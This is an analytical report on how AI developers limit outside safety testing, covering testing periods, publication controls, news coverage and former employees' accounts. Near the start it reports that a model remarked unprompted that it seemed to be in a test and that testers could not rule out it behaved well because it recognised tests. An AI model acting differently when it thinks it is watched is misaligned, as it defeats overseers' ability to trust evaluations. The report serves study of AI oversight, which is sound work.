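Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the better documented cases. UK AISI received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week. In the card, Anthropic wrote that the two organisations had sent summaries of their initial findings "on fairly short notice", but this statement doesn't explain why the time was short.

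Both testers called their findings preliminary, and both faced the problem that the model may have recognised it was being tested, which more time might have helped with. In UK AISI's scenarios, the model's output included unprompted remarks that it seemed to be in a test 16.6 percent of the time, against 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo found less strategic deception than in the comparison models, but couldn't rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Anthropic reported no significant differences between the snapshots it had shared and the final model on the points studied, so the testers at least had a version close to the final one.

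Security is a weak explanation for the seven-day testing period. The card mentions pilot use outside Anthropic before the release, so Anthropic was willing to let some outsiders use unreleased versions. The card doesn't date that pilot, though, and pilot users presumably had the ordinary safeguards, which testers sometimes need to remove. But UK AISI is a government body that routinely handles sensitive models, and it is hard to see what danger a second week would have added. A fixed launch date would be a simpler explanation, though Anthropic hasn't given that as its reason.

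### Developers and models outside the count

None of the eleven releases comes from Google, Meta or xAI, but that doesn't mean these companies gave outside testers freer access. Google disclosed a fair amount in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which described black-box access for "a number of weeks", as quoted by miclchen. But when Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, thezvi complained that Google had not named the outside institutions that tested it. The AI Agent Index, a survey hosted at MIT, noted that Google also mentioned external testers for the Gemini app without identifying them.

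According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as the one Google eventually published for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and safety experts criticised both. In the introduction to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI presents the safety assessment as its own work.

Ranking developers by how many limits they leave unexplained would reward secrecy. A company that doesn't name its testers has disclosed no limit, so it has none to explain and would rank above Anthropic, which published the date UK AISI got the model.

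The count also excludes the newest flagship models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on UK AISI's alignment tests, Apollo's alignment tests, and UK AISI's evaluation of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which would be a ninth time limit, but whether OpenAI gave a reason for it still needs checking. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that external testing agreed with its own conclusions about the model's ability to do AI research, but doesn't name the testers there. METR includes an evaluation of that model in its list of evaluations.

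The pace of these releases is some evidence about schedules. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and its next top model, Claude Fable 5.2, 48 days later on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Twenty business days of testing would take up 28 of those days, and the company would also need time to finish training and to act on what the testers found. Google and OpenAI also released flagships that November, all within about ten days of each other. A company in that position could want thorough outside testing and still struggle to fit it in, at least if it insists that outsiders test something close to the finished model.

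### Explanations OpenAI has given

OpenAI's older explanations concern what it tells the public. The GPT-4 report of March 2023 cited both competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's architecture, but didn't indicate whether either would have been enough by itself. Citing both was a fairly unusual admission of mixed motives, because OpenAI could have mentioned only safety.

The second explanation came in September 2024 with o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Like the first, it openly gave a commercial reason alongside a safety one. OpenAI showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the raw version. It said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of trouble.

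These two statements show that OpenAI has been willing to name competition as a reason for secrecy, but they don't show why it limited outside testing. OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture from the public but had begun recruiting outside experts to test the model about seven months before launch. METR had access to the smaller version of o1 from 28 August and the preview of the larger one from 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September, three days before release, according to miclchen. A wish to hide o1's raw reasoning from users and competitors doesn't explain those dates.

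OpenAI later gave several outside organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought, according to its external testing page. It still treated the reasoning as something to protect, since it kept long extracts out of METR's published report. The testers had signed non-disclosure agreements, which were evidently enough protection for OpenAI to show them what it would not make public. So if a developer tells an evaluator that it can't share something because competitors would benefit, the evaluator can fairly ask why a confidentiality agreement wouldn't solve the problem.

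When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report in April 2025, it gave a different sort of reason, saying that the model was "not a frontier model", Fortune reported. This is a claim that the model needs less scrutiny, not a security, commercial or schedule reason. Readers can partly check such a claim by comparing the model's scores with those of its predecessors. Even if true, the claim would not settle how much outside testing a model should get, since METR tested GPT-4.5, which OpenAI also called "not a frontier model".

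OpenAI's explanation for gpt-oss bears most directly on testing. These were open-weight models, which anyone could download and modify. The main safety question was whether a malicious user could fine-tune one to make it highly capable in biology or hacking. OpenAI ran that fine-tuning itself, then invited outside assessors to review its methods and results. It said that the experiments needed "infrastructure and technical expertise that is not commonly available outside of major AI labs", and that independent evaluations therefore probably would not have led directly to insights into the worst case.

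OpenAI says the review took several weeks, during which it shared test outputs and details of the fine-tuning. It changed the procedure in response to some recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. If this account is right, the assessors had real influence.

The practical reason is believable, because few nonprofits can afford large training runs, but it is incomplete. OpenAI could have lent an evaluator computing power, as it did on a different scale for the Hugging Face investigation a year later. That would have taken money and staff time, which may be the fuller explanation. The practical reason does at least fit the limit, whereas fear of theft would have made no sense as a reason to keep outsiders from fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI was about to give away.

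### What OpenAI's terms allow

OpenAI sorts its outside testing into three types. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to an early checkpoint. In methodology reviews, such as the one for gpt-oss, they assess OpenAI's methods and evidence. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of specialists tried a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Choosing a type already limits the testing, because a reviewer who sees only OpenAI's results may miss a danger OpenAI never tested for.

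By default, OpenAI gives assessors models and information that it intends to make public or put into production. It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models or non-public information, when it judges that an evaluation needs it, and says that such access requires strict security measures. OpenAI uses security to justify precautions on deeper access, but doesn't present it as a reason for short access. On the page, it gives no standard length for an evaluation and doesn't explain how it decides the length.

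Publication terms are much more detailed. The contract excerpts that OpenAI reproduces let assessors use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, discloses no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval.

The broad definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released to the public by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tested an early checkpoint and customers received a later version, its results may therefore stay confidential after the launch. According to another excerpt, most information other than trade secrets stops being confidential after two years.

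The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator bound by that clause could not publish its contract without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts, since outsiders would otherwise know even less about these arrangements. But OpenAI chose the excerpts and describes them as illustrative, and a particular evaluator may have negotiated better or worse terms.

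OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Confidentiality is hard to classify as a motive because material can be confidential for security or commercial reasons. OpenAI mentions intellectual property in the same passage, so commercial secrets are part of it. Accuracy is a fair concern, and evaluators presumably share it. But a developer worried only about mistakes could ask to comment before publication, and wouldn't need a right of approval, which lets it stop the publication altogether.

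In its report on GPT-5, METR attributed the approval requirement to the sensitive information it had received, and noted that none of the other reports on its website had needed such approval. METR also received much more access than usual for GPT-5. The requirement therefore coincided with the extra information, as one would expect if the information was the reason for it. But METR named OpenAI's communications and legal team as the reviewer. Communications staff normally look after a company's reputation, so reputation may have mattered too, although in many companies they also handle all public communications.

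OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes one obvious way of influencing a report, but the evaluator's wish to be invited back could still influence it.

### Whether silence suggests a hidden motive

The lack of a stated reason for the eight unexplained time limits is suspicious only if developers usually give their reasons when those reasons are respectable.

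Probabilities make the condition exact. Let H be the hypothesis that the developer has a motive it wants to hide, I the hypothesis that its motive is innocent, and S the observation that it stays silent. Then

P(H | S) = P(S | H) P(H) / [P(S | H) P(H) + P(S | I) P(I)]

Suppose a reader starts out thinking that a developer who limits testing is equally likely to have a hidden motive or an innocent one. If 95 percent of developers with a hidden motive give no reason for the limit, and 90 percent of innocent developers also give none, silence raises the probability of a hidden motive from 50 percent to about 51 percent. If only half of innocent developers stay silent, it rises to about 66 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of silence as evidence depends mostly on how often innocent developers explain themselves.

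None of the eight time limits in the table comes with a reason. Either all eight had a hidden motive, or developers with innocent motives often give no reason, which is more plausible. Eight cases from two companies are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they make it hard to claim that an innocent developer would probably have given a reason.

A developer with something to hide can offer a pretext instead of staying silent. Suppose enough of these developers give a respectable cover story that only 60 percent stay silent, compared with 90 percent of innocent developers. Silence then lowers the probability of a hidden motive from 50 percent to 40 percent. This may be too generous to developers, since an invented reason risks exposure and silence carries very little risk. Still, a reader who distrusts a company has reason to distrust its explanations at least as much as its silence.

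Developers with nothing to hide have several ordinary reasons for not explaining a limit. The simplest is that almost nobody requires them to, and their own policies leave them plenty of room. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". That wording doesn't commit Google to explaining its decisions, such as how much time it gives testers.

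Legal caution is another cause of this silence. A stated reason is a factual claim that a regulator, a journalist or an opponent in court can later compare with internal messages. Even a harmless explanation, such as a shortage of engineers to keep an unreleased model running for outsiders, could be used against the company if the model later caused harm. A cautious lawyer will therefore usually prefer a card that gives dates and no reasons. Innocent and guilty companies both have this reason to stay silent, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

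A developer may also give no reason for a limit because nobody decided on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI had three working days and CAISI had a week. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take significant time. That explains Apollo's choice, but not why Anthropic supplied the model when it did. The different testing periods don't look like the result of a single rule. More probably, the launch date was already fixed when training finished, and each tester got whatever time was left after the paperwork. In that case, nobody at Anthropic need have decided that UK AISI should have three days. The company would still be responsible for the result, since it could have moved the launch.

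Sometimes it is unclear whether anyone imposed a limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration of that model's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break the safeguards, had confirmed that the configuration blocked all verified high-severity attacks of this kind. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this, which is a serious complaint about assurance whatever the cause. But an evaluator can miss a check because the developer refused it, because the safeguards changed too late, or because the test version was faulty, and only a refusal would reflect a motive for limiting testing.

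A developer's silence is better evidence of how much access it gave than of why it limited access. A forum post on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Anthropic model released in 2024, inferred that UK AISI had received only very shallow access, "since Anthropic would have said if not". This is reasonable because generous access reflects well on a developer and is easy to mention. Anthropic's card also gave the inference some support, as it described its techniques for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal. The inference could still be wrong, because people sometimes leave out harmless facts by accident.

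A developer's silence about its motives deserves more weight when it had promised openness and someone has asked it directly. Google came close to this in 2025. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publishing information about its models' capabilities and risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. When Fortune asked, a spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google first gave that answer on 2 April, and a week later it still had not published a card.

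An innocent company in that position had good reason to explain the delay, and could have done so in a sentence. Google didn't, which is mildly suspicious, more so than the absence of a reason in a system card that no one had asked about. But the missing document was a public report, not access for a tester, and Google did publish a card afterwards. The most natural reading is that Google put the release ahead of the paperwork. That would be a schedule reason, embarrassing for a company that had promised transparency, but it has little to do with hiding a danger.

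## What investigative journalism can establish about motives

When a developer doesn't explain a limit, journalists can ask the people who worked under it or negotiated it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described short testing periods and restricted access at unnamed companies. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. All three reports relied on unnamed sources.

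| | Financial Times, April 2025 | Axios, July 2026 | Reuters, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of unnamed sources | Eight | Not given | At least three |
| Their position | "Familiar with the matter"; later coverage mentions a current tester and a former technical employee | Testers | Two familiar with the negotiations, one with earlier dealings |
| Documents | Later coverage mentions no internal record | None cited | One evaluation contract |
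| Company's reply | OpenAI defended its tests as efficient and balanced | None on the testing periods | Both companies disputed part of the account |
| Who supplied the motive | Unnamed sources, who pointed to competition | Nobody described a company's motive | Unnamed sources, who pointed to trade secrets |

### OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025

Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarizes a Financial Times report that cited eight people. According to the report, OpenAI's staff and the groups that assess its models had recently had just days for their evaluations, and fewer resources than before. GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Windows Central repeated a source's claim that the GPT-4 tests had uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in, so a test lasting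 days might well have missed them. A current tester called the new pace "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The short testing periods are the best supported part of the newspaper's account. Anyone who tested a model would know how long they had, and OpenAI's system cards show that METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and 15 with o3. METR also complained on the record about its time with o3. Fifteen days is rather longer than "just days" suggests, but the newspaper's sources may have been describing other testers or OpenAI's own staff.

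The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable because "testing" covers several activities. For GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported from unnamed sources that staff had nine days to test its safety before launch. Yet OpenAI's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes more than 100 external red teamers with access to various snapshots for several months. Both accounts can be true if staff ran formal tests on a late version and the outsiders had already tested earlier ones. A drop from six months to a few days may therefore overstate the change if the first figure covers all the testing and the second covers only the last stage.

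According to The Decoder, the unnamed sources also said that OpenAI wanted to speed up its releases to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. That is a commercial motive for launching early, and it creates a schedule motive for keeping tests short. It doesn't imply that anyone at OpenAI wanted outsiders to find fewer problems.

OpenAI's own staff were also short of time, which favours this explanation over a security one. They already worked with the models, so a fear that outsiders might steal or misuse the models can't explain the rush. A shortage of staff or computing power could explain it, though, and the sources did complain of fewer resources.

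According to The Decoder, OpenAI defended its tests by pointing to efficiency gains from automated testing. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI promised special tests for misuse, which involve fine-tuning a model on custom data to see how dangerous it could become, but ran them only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, that it followed best practices and that it documented them transparently. A former technical employee had also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of finished models. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the versions it released.

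None of these replies disputes that the tests had become shorter. Automation is a fair reason why OpenAI might need less time for the tests it runs itself, but it is a much weaker answer to METR's complaint, since it gives METR no extra time to design its own tests. Heidecke came closest to acknowledging a schedule motive on the record when he mentioned speed, but he was describing a trade-off that every company makes, and he didn't claim that competition had decided it.

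The newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story the following week, and a spokesperson referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, the policy under which OpenAI assesses dangerous capabilities. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, covered the update on 16 April, five days after the Financial Times story, and reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A policy updated that week couldn't explain why testers had been short of time before the update.

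Competition may well have shortened the tests in the spring, but OpenAI could evidently find more time when it chose to. That summer, while it still faced competition, it gave METR about three weeks with GPT-5. OpenAI says other outsiders also assessed the model for deception, hacking ability and help with planning laboratory work.

### Short tests and shared access in 2026

Axios published its report in the week after the Hugging Face attack became public. Some testers told Axios they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reached too quickly to run large or thorough evaluations before the launch.

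The complaints Axios reported about short testing periods are easy to believe, since UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the published record. But Axios did not name the developers, so readers cannot match the complaints to particular releases or ask a company about them. It is also hard to tell how new the problem was, since some testing periods were already that short in early 2025.

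Axios presented these complaints in the context of a race to market and soaring computing costs. Both are plausible causes, but the link is the reporter's framing, and nobody in the article claims to have heard a developer explain why it shortened a test. The motive for the usage cap is especially unclear. A company might impose one because computing power is scarce, because it would rather sell that capacity to customers, or because it wants to stop someone from collecting enough answers to train an imitation of the model. That last reason could be a security motive, a commercial one or both.

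Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher who spoke under his own name, gave the fullest explanation in the article. Companies give access to their private models voluntarily, he said, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all result from this.

Chan was explaining what makes the limits possible. An evaluator with no right to access a model has to accept a week if that is all the developer offers, whether the developer is worried about theft, a rival or its launch date. Voluntary access is equally consistent with all three motives, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Chan's explanation does bear on remedies, because a legal right to adequate time would help evaluators even if nobody learned why developers had given them so little.

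His explanation works less well for expensive benchmarks. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would need zero-days, which are security flaws still unknown to the software's maker. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A law that guaranteed access to models wouldn't lower that price, although it could make developers pay it. Some weak testing has causes outside any developer's access policy, so not every gap in testing is evidence of a company's motives.

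### The negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that as recently as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

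The same two people said the reason was the companies' fear that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the two described precautions under discussion: company employees might observe the embedded teams at work, and an evaluator embedded at one developer might have to stay away from the others during that time.

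This is the most specific account of a motive in any of the three investigations. The ban on evaluators working for two companies at once supports it, because such a ban helps keep secrets from competitors but does little to stop a hacker from stealing the model. Editorial control supports it less strongly, because a company worried about trade secrets could cut only those secrets from a report. Control over the rest of the text would also let the company tone down or delay a finding that was merely embarrassing, so reputation may have been a further motive that the sources did not mention or did not know about.

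Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. This can lead to arguments and redactions. A redaction made for a genuine commercial reason can therefore still remove evidence of danger.

Reuters, which had also seen a contract, reported that the language developers use in certain contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information in their reports without the company's consent. The contract is good evidence that at least one developer had this power, and the excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 contain a similar term. But the contract reveals little about motive, because a confidentiality clause doesn't state why a company wanted it or how the company has used it. Reuters noted that technology companies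 typically impose such terms on firms they work with, so the clause may not reflect any particular decision about AI testing.

Both companies answered Reuters with qualified denials. Anthropic said it was inaccurate to describe all of its discussions and work with independent evaluators as seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators published. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and established a working relationship.

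OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Because the denial referred to the "full text", it does not rule out a right to approve parts of a report. It also concerned what OpenAI was seeking in October, and in June METR had still needed OpenAI's approval to publish on GPT-5.6 Sol.

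By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have evolved, according to one person familiar with the matter. Reuters reported no such shift at OpenAI. A single unnamed source is weak evidence of a change of position, but there was firmer evidence on 15 October, when Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR and described its terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* summarised them. Six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could require narrowly defined redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could challenge the redactions in public without revealing what they covered.

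A company is unlikely to stop fearing the loss of trade secrets within three days. Anthropic either decided that redactions would protect it well enough or had begun the negotiation by asking for more than it needed. Reuters' article appeared the following week, so it can't have caused the shift, but the reporter's questions might have, since such questions often reach a company well before publication.

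Anthropic's new terms also suggest that trade secrets are only part of the explanation. The company was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two receive more information and don't need approval. If Anthropic worried only about how much an evaluator could reveal, it would have put the tightest controls on METR, which sees the most. How well Anthropic knows an evaluator may matter too, since the approval rights it described to Reuters were for firms new to the company. METR may also have had the standing to refuse worse terms.

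SecureBio started in the first tier, even though it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its new task was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, where a careless sentence could help someone build one. That risk would be a good security reason for requiring approval, but Reuters did not report that Anthropic gave this reason. Anthropic also said it would consider wider access and publication rights after the review. Without further explanation from Anthropic, the approval requirement could reflect the subject, the newness of the arrangement, or both.

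### What unnamed sources are in a position to know

An unnamed source can know one thing firsthand and be guessing about another. A tester who had the model for six days knows how long the access lasted. If the same tester says that OpenAI was afraid of falling behind Google, the claim might come from a meeting with executives, office talk or the news. Reporters usually know which, but readers can't tell from a phrase like "familiar with the matter".

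Having many sources helps less with motives than with facts about access. Accounts from eight people who each had a few days to test are strong evidence that tests were short. But if all eight heard about the competitive pressure from the same manager, they count as one source on the motive, and one person who attended the meeting that set the launch date would be better evidence than all of them. Coverage of the Financial Times story doesn't show how many of its eight sources spoke about competition.

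The negotiations that Reuters described put its sources in a better position to know developers' motives. A developer that asks for control over publication will normally have to explain why, so even someone on the evaluators' side could have heard the reason directly. But Reuters did not identify which side its sources were on. The trade-secret explanation would be close to an admission if it came from a developer's employee, but an evaluator would be reporting what the developer said. A company can offer a pretext in a private negotiation as easily as in public.

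Sources have interests too. Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions, including independent control of findings, in a public letter the month before, and a story about developers demanding editorial control would strengthen their case. Someone at a developer might likewise prefer to cite "trade secrets" rather than give a less respectable explanation. An interest doesn't make a claim false, however, and sources can often speak only anonymously. Reuters' sources declined to be named because the matter was private, and some evaluators have signed contracts whose terms are confidential. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

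Time pressure is much easier to report than a security motive because a deadline affects everyone who works on a test. Testers know when the model arrived and when it launched, and many can compare it with earlier releases. A reporter can therefore ask several people the same question and check their answers against the system card. The people under pressure also have a grievance, which makes them more likely to talk.

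Far fewer people witness a security decision. Suppose a developer's security team learns that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal the company's model weights, and advises against giving outsiders deep access. Perhaps a dozen people read the assessment. They have strong reasons not to discuss it with a reporter, since a leak could tell the attacker what the company knows. The evaluator hears only that deeper access is unavailable, and may attribute this to secrecy or haste. Even employees can lack the relevant information. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", and that it had been hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

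News reports would therefore contain more about schedules than about security even if the two motives were equally common. The Financial Times story gives no security explanation, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI had no security motive. OpenAI's own staff were also short of time, which is much better evidence because a fear of outsiders would not have caused it.

Commercial motives fall in between. Product and legal staff discuss them widely, and they come up whenever a company negotiates a contract, as Reuters found. But a company has little reason to put them in writing for outsiders. Reuters saw a contract, but the best evidence for any of these motives would be a message or memo written when the company made its decision.

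### When several articles come from one investigation

Within hours of the Financial Times story, several other outlets had repeated its claim that OpenAI's testers had only days to run their tests. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), published in Semafor, an established outlet, credited the newspaper for the claim. Investing.com, City AM, The Decoder and Windows Central also drew on the story. Of the six outlets, only the Financial Times had interviewed the eight people.

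Five independent reports are much stronger evidence than one report and four articles that repeat it. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if its claim is true as if it is false. Five independent reports would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 3⁵, or 243. One report and four articles that repeat it would multiply the odds by only about 3, because the articles would probably have followed the report whether or not it was right.

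An independent report adds something the original did not contain, such as a new witness, a document, or an answer the company gave to that outlet. Obsolete's article is partly independent, because its reporter asked OpenAI about the story and got a response. That response adds to the evidence on how OpenAI defended itself, but it doesn't confirm how long anyone had to test. METR's caveat about o3 and the figures in OpenAI's system cards independently confirm that tests were short, since neither depends on the Financial Times's sources. Neither includes a motive, so the newspaper is still the only source for the claim about competition.

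A claim about motive can also change when other outlets repeat it. The Decoder cited the newspaper's sources as saying that OpenAI was keeping pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com instead mentioned competition from new Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. A reader of both articles might conclude that insiders had blamed American and Chinese rivals, but Investing.com may have added the mention of DeepSeek as background.

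Reuters' October investigation spread in the same way across languages. Soni's French article, *Derrière l'appel lancé par le secteur de l'IA en faveur d'évaluations indépendantes*, is Reuters' own machine translation of the English one. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic serán investigados por prácticas internas de privacidad y seguridad* (2026) retold the story in Spanish and added commentary on the independence of audits. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. In Ukrainian, RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reported that OpenAI made those changes itself, which would be far stronger evidence that it wanted to manage its reputation.

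A second article from the same newsroom may add less than it seems to. Reuters' report of 15 October again cited a person who said Anthropic had become more open in the talks. That person may well have been the source for Reuters' earlier report that this shift had happened by 8 October. The new evidence in the later article came from Anthropic, which had published its terms by then.

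## Letters and accounts from former employees

Named former employees are easier to judge than a newspaper's unnamed sources, because readers can find out what job they held and when they left. They may also have heard discussions that no evaluator attends. But most people who leave an AI company weren't in the meeting that decided how long outsiders could have access to a model, so even a sincere account from them is limited evidence of the company's motives.

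An employee who took part in a decision to limit outside testing can report the reasons colleagues gave and the objections they raised. This is the best testimony on motive, although executives can mislead their colleagues as well as the public. An employee who only carried out the decision, for instance by setting up an evaluator's account, can report how long the access lasted and what the evaluator lacked, but may have to guess at the reason. Someone who worked on another project can describe the company's culture, such as whether managers rewarded people for releasing products quickly. A hurried culture makes a schedule motive more likely but doesn't show that schedule pressure caused any particular limit.

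Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI until he resigned in May 2024. NBC4 Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's 'serious risks'*, a CNBC report, quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a judgement about culture. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which he knew at first hand. Neither remark concerns outside testers. A company that keeps its own safety researchers short of computing power might well give outsiders little support too, but Leike didn't claim that.

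### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, four anonymous current OpenAI employees and seven former ones, including Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter that became known as "Right to Warn". One current and one former Google DeepMind employee also signed it. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that the companies' own governance arrangements would not overcome those incentives. According to the letter, the companies had extensive non-public information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how serious the risks were. They had weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signatories did not trust all of them to do so voluntarily.

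The claim about incentives is mostly an inference that outsiders could also make, since oversight can delay a product or damage its reputation. It carries a little more weight coming from people who worked inside these companies. But the signatories did not explain any particular access limit. They did not name an evaluator who got too little time or describe a meeting at which executives chose to keep an evaluator out.

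A constant incentive also can't explain why OpenAI gave METR far more time with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5, though it could explain why outsiders generally get less access than they ask for.

The signatories were much better witnesses on confidentiality, because they knew what they had signed. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be at fault. These agreements help explain why outsiders hear so little about the reasons for access limits, although they are not access limits themselves, since they restrict employees and not evaluators.

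The letter asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people from criticising the company. It also asked them to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after internal reporting has failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate is important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and board-level safety committee. Reporting a problem through a hotline may get it fixed, but the public still wouldn't learn why a company gave a tester only a week.

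### Exit agreements and the shortage of testimony

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a non-disparagement agreement that never expired and losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Staff at a fast-growing company can hold much of their wealth in this form. That month OpenAI reversed the policy and sent former employees a memo, which CNBC saw, acknowledging that it might have told them they had to sign to keep their equity. A spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language sooner.

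Under OpenAI's old policy, former employees could praise the company freely but risked losing a large sum if they criticized it, so the testimony from those years probably understates how much criticism there was. The policy also meant that the critics who spoke were those who felt strongly enough about the company's conduct to take that risk, not necessarily those who had seen how it made decisions.

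Ending OpenAI's non-disparagement policy removed only some of the limits on what former employees can say. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even when it reveals no secret. Former employees released from that clause may still be bound by a confidentiality clause, which forbids them to reveal secrets whether or not they mean to criticize the company. They may then call OpenAI reckless, but may not describe a meeting where someone proposed cutting a test to a week. As a result, the public probably hears more about culture than about decisions, although testimony about decisions would be far more useful for judging motive.

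### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was working with people at several companies on monitorability, or how well people can follow an AI system's reasoning and catch misbehaviour in it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for pacing.

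The Wall Street Journal broke the story. In the passage that thezvi quotes, people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had dismissed the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the researchers had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 8 October the researchers published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and several of its safety committees, and gave their own accounts on X. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day.

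Korbak gave the most detailed account of a dismissal, which The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that nobody specified what he had said or when, or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job".

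Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email inbox. Wang said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, Financial Express reported. By her account, IT did not act, and her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. She opened a sensitive email by mistake, told the executive immediately, and asked IT again to remove her access.

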